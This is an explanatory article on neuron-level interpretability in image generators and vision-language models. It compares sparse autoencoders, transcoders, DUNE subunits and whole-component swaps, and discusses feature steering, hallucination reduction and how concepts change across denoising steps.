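The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ computes a value for every feature, and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the original vector as $\hat{x}$ by multiplying each column of $W_{dec}$ by its feature's value and adding the results. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is therefore its feature's direction in the model's activations.

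Training usually minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the copying error and the second penalises the total size of the active features. Shabalin and colleagues leave out the second term because $\mathrm{Top}_k$ already limits how many features are active. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronEye*, use both, and in their version the penalty mainly keeps the active features small.

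An SAE can separate concepts that share a neuron. For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons, with values (4, 3) for horses, (4, −3) for windows and (−5, 0) for trees. The first neuron is polysemantic because its value is 4 for both horses and windows. Suppose also that an SAE has three features with the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0), and that its encoder uses the same directions. A horse patch produces the raw values 5, 1.4 and −4. With $k = 1$, only the 5 remains, and the decoder turns it back into (4, 3). The first feature is therefore active for horses but not for windows or trees, which each activate a feature of their own.

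The same example shows how an SAE can fail. If a patch contains both a horse and a window and their activations add up, the layer outputs (8, 0). The first two features tie at 6.4, the SAE keeps one of them, and the copy is about (5.1, 3.8) or (5.1, −3.8). A larger $k$ would help, but it would make each activation a mixture of more features. The loss also rewards accurate, sparse copies rather than meaningful features, so a feature may not match anything a person could name.

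### Errors from the second training run

An SAE comes from a second training run, and its features depend on how well that run went. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) replaced the final activations of DINOv2, an image encoder, with reconstructions from seven kinds of SAE. With six of them, classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to between 77.6% and 82.9%. The seventh kept it at 84.3%, but the images that most activated its features had less in common than those that most activated the encoder's own neurons. Retraining an SAE also gives different features. Even with a design meant to be stable, features from runs with different random starts had an average similarity of about 87%.

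An accurate copy doesn't show that the features are useful either. When Shabalin and colleagues first trained SAEs on the image generator FLUX.1, more than 99% of the features were "dead" (they hardly ever activated), but the copies could still explain over 60% of the variance. The few live features all described a small number of directions in FLUX's activations that vary far more than the rest. Rescaling the activations before training reduced the dead features to less than 30%.

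Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, found the same problem when they trained 150 SAEs on two other generators. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features.

An SAE feature is also harder to trace through the network than a neuron. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) point out in *DifFRACT* that a feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. We can therefore know that a "horse" feature is active without knowing which neurons compute it or how it affects the next layer.

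### Neurons and learned features in FLUX

Shabalin and colleagues directly compared neurons with learned features in FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at a layer about halfway through the model. The SAE had 64,000 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The images came from the Schnell version, which can generate an image in a single step.

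They also tested ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations), which builds its list of directions without training an encoder. It goes through a set of activation vectors and approximates each one as a sparse sum of directions already on the list. If the error is above a threshold, it adds the vector itself to the list, so every ITDA feature can be traced to one position in one picture.

To score a feature, the researchers marked its activations in blue on the images that activated it most. The multimodal model Gemini 2.0 Flash described what the marked images had in common, then classified individual images by whether they fit the description. The score is the accuracy of these classifications.

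The SAE and ITDA features had similar scores. Feed-forward neurons generally scored lower, but a few scored extremely well. These few were active on connected areas of the picture with a consistent meaning. Shabalin and colleagues think they probably help generate those areas, but didn't test this by switching the neurons off.

I think this is good evidence that a typical FLUX neuron is harder to describe than a typical SAE feature, but it doesn't rule out good concept neurons. The SAE also reads the residual stream, which contains the summed output of all earlier layers, while the neurons belong to one feed-forward layer. An SAE trained on those neurons' activations would give a cleaner comparison.

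The scores also don't capture differences that matter for editing pictures. ITDA and SAE features got similar scores, although ITDA features mostly matched colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often matched objects such as hats and faces. Shabalin and colleagues caution that the scoring method may favour simple properties such as colour.

SAE features had some causal effect, but it depended on the prompt. Adding the direction of an "anime style" feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a direction could remove only small details.

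In *One-Step Is Enough*, Surkov and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model, because polysemantic activations are hard to interpret directly. Their benchmark, RIEBench, edits a picture during generation by turning individual SAE features on and off. These edits changed the pictures, and the transformer blocks whose features had the most effect varied with the type of edit. This is evidence that the features play a causal role in generation, whereas the FLUX scores for neurons measure only how easy the neurons are to describe.

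### Splitting a neuron without an approximate copy

DUNE (disentangling units with no error) keeps the model's own neurons and splits each polysemantic one into several subunits. It relies on the idea that if a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, different units in the previous layer probably activate it in each case.

For neuron $u$, the method collects the image positions that activate it most. If $W_u$ holds the neuron's input weights and $q$ the previous layer's activations, the contributions of the previous units are

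$$c = W_u \odot q$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. DUNE rescales each list of contributions to length 1 and groups similar lists with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself. Each group becomes a subunit. An input weight goes entirely to one subunit, or to a few, if the previous unit contributes clearly more to their groups than to the rest. Otherwise all the subunits share it equally.

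Suppose a neuron has input weights 2, 1 and 3. The three units that feed it have values 4, 2 and 0 for dogs, and 0, 2 and 3 for violins.

| | Input weights | Value for dogs | Value for violins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Dog subunit | 2, 0.5, 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Violin subunit | 0, 0.5, 3 | 1 | 10 |

The original neuron barely distinguishes dogs from violins, but its subunits do. The subunits' weights add up to the neuron's original weights, so their values always add up to the neuron's original value before the nonlinear function, and the model's output stays the same.

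Bağcı and colleagues measured how similar each unit's top images were in DINOv2. The average score was 36.2 for the original neurons, 56.9 for the best SAE and 64.9 for DUNE. They also ran a stricter test, measuring how well a one-concept description predicted a unit's activity over a whole collection of images. The original neurons scored 10.5, the best SAE 33.0 and DUNE 34.1, so DUNE's advantage over SAEs nearly disappeared, though both still scored far above the neurons. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

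DUNE separates the concepts that share a neuron, but it works on each neuron independently, so a concept spread over 50 neurons may end up in 50 subunits. An SAE can collect these contributions in a single feature. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy, and also that DUNE's subunits are often weakly active or negative, unlike the sparse features of an SAE.

They then compared original neurons, SAE features and DUNE's subunits by trying to remove concepts from captions. To remove "cake" from LLaVA-OneVision's captions of COCO photographs, they asked the model whether the picture contained a cake, estimated how much each subunit raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No", and set the highest-ranking subunits to negative values. At several rates of successful removal, DUNE kept more of the caption's other concepts than interventions on the original neurons or the four best SAEs did.

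This is a fairer test than many earlier ablations because it measures both the loss of the target and the damage to everything else. It shows that intervening on neurons is less selective here. But forcing a subunit to a negative value does more than remove its contribution, and may produce activations that never occur when the model processes ordinary photographs.

### Steering image generators with one feature

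To edit a generated picture with an SAE, a user first has to find the right feature among many thousands. D-Scope does this without written labels. For each feature, it takes the 64 image patches that activate the feature most, each from a different picture, and averages their SigLIP 2 vectors, giving more weight to stronger activations. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, places images and text in a shared space, so when a user types "red dress", for example, D-Scope can pick the feature whose average is closest to the text's vector.

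Direct matching may pick a feature for dresses rather than for redness. The contrastive version therefore subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before it searches. It then adds the chosen direction $\hat{u}$ to the activations $h$ inside the dress at every denoising step $t$:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat{u}$$

Here $M_p$ is 1 at positions inside the dress and 0 elsewhere, $\rho$ sets the strength, and $R(t)$ adjusts for the typical size of the activations at that step.

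Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 edits, such as turning a table into a wooden one. As a reference, they used a dense direction, which they computed from the difference between activations for the original picture and for a picture generated from the desired prompt. They measured how much closer the edited region came to the requested text:

| Generator | Best SAE, share of the dense direction's gain | Average over 15 SAEs |
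|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 86% | 79% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 78% | 69% |
| SANA teacher | 86% | 82% |

A single feature can therefore produce most of the change that the dense direction produces, even though the search for the feature never uses the desired picture. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best strength separately for each edit. They also used SigLIP 2 both to find the feature and to score the result. The main comparison includes no neurons, so it doesn't show whether the best single neuron would do much worse.

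The edits also spread beyond the region where the researchers applied them. On SANA-Sprint, the change outside the region was usually slightly larger with a single feature than with the dense direction. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the outside change without bringing the dress any closer to "red dress". The patches that activate a feature show what it responds to, but its effect on the image depends on how later layers process its direction. As with the GAN's door units, we can't predict exactly what an intervention will produce from how well a feature matches a concept.

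### Steering models that describe pictures

In captioning models, researchers have mostly used SAE features to make answers more accurate. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and called its features neurons in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*. Of about 65,000 features, ten were among the 20 most active for every picture and seemed to reflect general textures and colours. The other highly active features varied from picture to picture and often matched things such as cats or grass.

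Setting these image-specific features to zero lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects from 84.6% to 63.1%. Accuracy was 84.7% with the ten constant features removed and 84.3% with random features removed. The random features are a weak control because most of them were probably at or near zero already. The researchers took them from outside the 20 most active, and the SAE was set to keep no more than 20 features active. The ten constant features are a better control because they were strongly active, and removing them did not lower accuracy.

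The steering method compares the features $z(v)$ of a picture with the features $z(v')$ of a noisy copy and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{z} = z(v) + \lambda\,\bigl(z(v) - z(v')\bigr)$$

If a camera feature is at 3 in the clean picture and 1 in the noisy one, $\lambda = 1$ raises it to 5. The method leaves the ten constant features unchanged. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 55.1% to 51.2%, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 16.4% to 14.8%. For the newer LLaVA-NeXT, these shares fell from 30.2% to 29.2% and from 10.9% to 9.6%.

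These gains are small and come from changing many features at once. For single features, Lyu and colleagues give examples rather than averages. In one, the model called a black apple red while a feature for strawberries was strongly active, and suppressing that feature corrected the answer.

NeuronEye puts the SAE inside the language model instead, at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-VL. Yan and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet name the features from their top patches and then grouped them into 64 clusters by the similarity of their names. A small trained network selects the clusters relevant to the question, such as "human" and "apparel" for a question about players' shirts. Other trained parts strengthen those features at the patches where they are most active. A final step weakens the directions that dominate the image vectors in a later layer.

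| Accuracy on CV-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL | With NeuronEye | LLaVA-1.6 | With NeuronEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 78.5% | 81.6% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Distance | 76.2% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 61.4% |
| Relations between objects | 87.2% | 89.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| Counting | 67.1% | 67.9% | 63.3% | 55.0% |

To test whether the clusters matter, the researchers assigned features to clusters at random. Without the final weakening step, the random clusters gave 78.6% overall on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 80.9% for the real ones. A version of the full method that used ordinary dense activations instead of SAE features reached 79.4%, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on the SAE. On medical images, which differ greatly from the training images, NeuronEye lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.1%.

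D-Scope and these two studies measure different things, so their effects can't be compared directly, even though D-Scope's look much larger. D-Scope forces a change that the user asked for, whereas a model that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve. NeuronEye and Contrastive Neuron Steering also change groups of features, so their averages are weak evidence about whether one feature controls one word. Bağcı and colleagues' cake test examines this more directly, although it too can suppress several units together.

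### Swapping whole components in Stable Diffusion 3.5

Researchers can also look for concepts in much larger parts of a model. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) ranked 1,375 components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each component is a whole feed-forward layer, an attention head's contribution through either image tokens or text tokens, or an attention bias.

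The method needs a way to tell early in the process what the final picture will show. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the picture from the generator's activations, using about 2.5 million questions and answers. To study the colour of a door, they generated one picture from a prompt with "red door" and another from the same noise with "blue door". They then scored each component $c$ by

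$$\mathrm{score}_c = \bigl\langle w_c(u_{red}) - w_c(u_{blue}),\; \bar{g}_c \bigr\rangle$$

where $w_c(u)$ is what the component adds to the image's residual stream for input $u$. The gradient $\bar{g}_c$ measures how strongly a change in that output shifts the reader's answer from "blue" towards "red", averaged over inputs between the two. The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the results. A component gets a high score if its output differs between the two pictures and the difference pushes the answer towards red.

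To test the ranking, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top components in one generation with those from the other at every denoising step. They tested style, colour saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour. A swap counted as successful if a language model judged that the picture now had the other generation's value.

| Components swapped | Random | Ranked from the decoded picture | Ranked from the activations |
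|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 33% | 56% |
| 8 | 9% | 39% | 65% |
| 16 | 9% | 59% | 81% |
| 32 | 13% | 60% | 86% |

The middle column shows how well an ordinary vision-language model answered the questions from the picture as it appeared at the same early step. It succeeded less often, which suggests that the activations already contain information not yet visible in the picture.

Four of 1,375 components is a less precise location than it sounds, because a single feed-forward layer counts as one component and contains thousands of neurons. The model has 24 blocks, so only about 24 of the 1,375 components are feed-forward layers for the image, and four components chosen at random will usually include none of them. Random components of the same type and depth as those four would be a stronger control.

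The highest-ranking components are also not specific to one attribute. Feed-forward layers in the early blocks, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute, while the other top components varied. Swapping the first layer's output may transfer much of the difference between the two pictures, whichever attribute is tested. Because the prompts differ in only one attribute, copying everything from the second picture would also count as success. The experiment shows that a few components can transfer an attribute, but not that they leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

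Whole components therefore give strong control but separate concepts poorly. To find where the model determines a door's colour, a researcher can use this ranking to choose which layers to search, then look for neurons or features inside them.

### How denoising changes what a label means

A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, so a unit may match hats at one step and do little at another.

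In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) studied when a concept becomes fixed during image generation. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" partway through, and checked whether the finished picture showed an old person. They repeated this with different switching points and random seeds to estimate the chance that a concept introduced at a given step would appear in the finished picture. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models.

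Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early in image generation. Age and gender could usually be added as late as the middle, and accessories in the middle or later. In Stable Diffusion XL, adding an accessory still worked half the time when roughly 41% of the process remained. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the success rate fell to half earlier, when about 53% remained.

The scene also affects how late an object can be added. In Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and an object that was unusual for its scene, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added early. So no single step suits every test of a "horse" unit.

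This experiment shows when the prompt can still change the picture, which may differ from when the activations contain the concept. Yamamoto and colleagues measured more directly when the activations contain a concept. At step 6 of 28, their reader could already answer many questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint. Its answers about materials and colours improved most between steps 6 and 13, and those about the number of objects after step 13. The prompt's influence also weakened, since attention to text tokens contributed a smaller share of the total score at later steps.

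Individual neurons change as well. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DiT2MoE*, measured the contribution of each feed-forward neuron $j$ at denoising step $b$ in the image generator Qwen-Image-2512:

$$q_j^{(b)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_b|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_b} |h_j(x)|\,\lVert w_j \rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{X}_b$ is the set of image tokens at that step, $h_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ its output weights. The output weights are fixed, so only the activations can make a neuron's contribution change. In the layer they examined, some neurons contributed far more than others across many tokens, and some contributed very different amounts at the four denoising steps.

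Huang and colleagues picked out neurons with pronounced changes, so their examples don't show how common such changes are. A change in a neuron's activation size also doesn't necessarily mean that it responds to a different concept. A hat neuron could respond to hats throughout but contribute mostly while the model generates details. Still, a fixed threshold can mislead. If such a neuron's typical activation on hats is 0.4 at the first step and 4 at the last, a threshold of 1 would classify it as inactive at the first step and as a hat detector at the last.

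This problem doesn't affect the value-layer units that NeMo searches, because their activations depend only on the prompt. The effect of switching a unit off may still vary from step to step, because the image's queries and the input to later layers change.

Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders on FLUX.1. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Without the denoising step as an extra input, the transcoders for the text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. With it, the researchers could trace how earlier features contribute to a later one at a given step. FLUX.1 tends to give an object its usual colour, and changing a group of features chosen using these links corrected this more often than changing the target feature alone.
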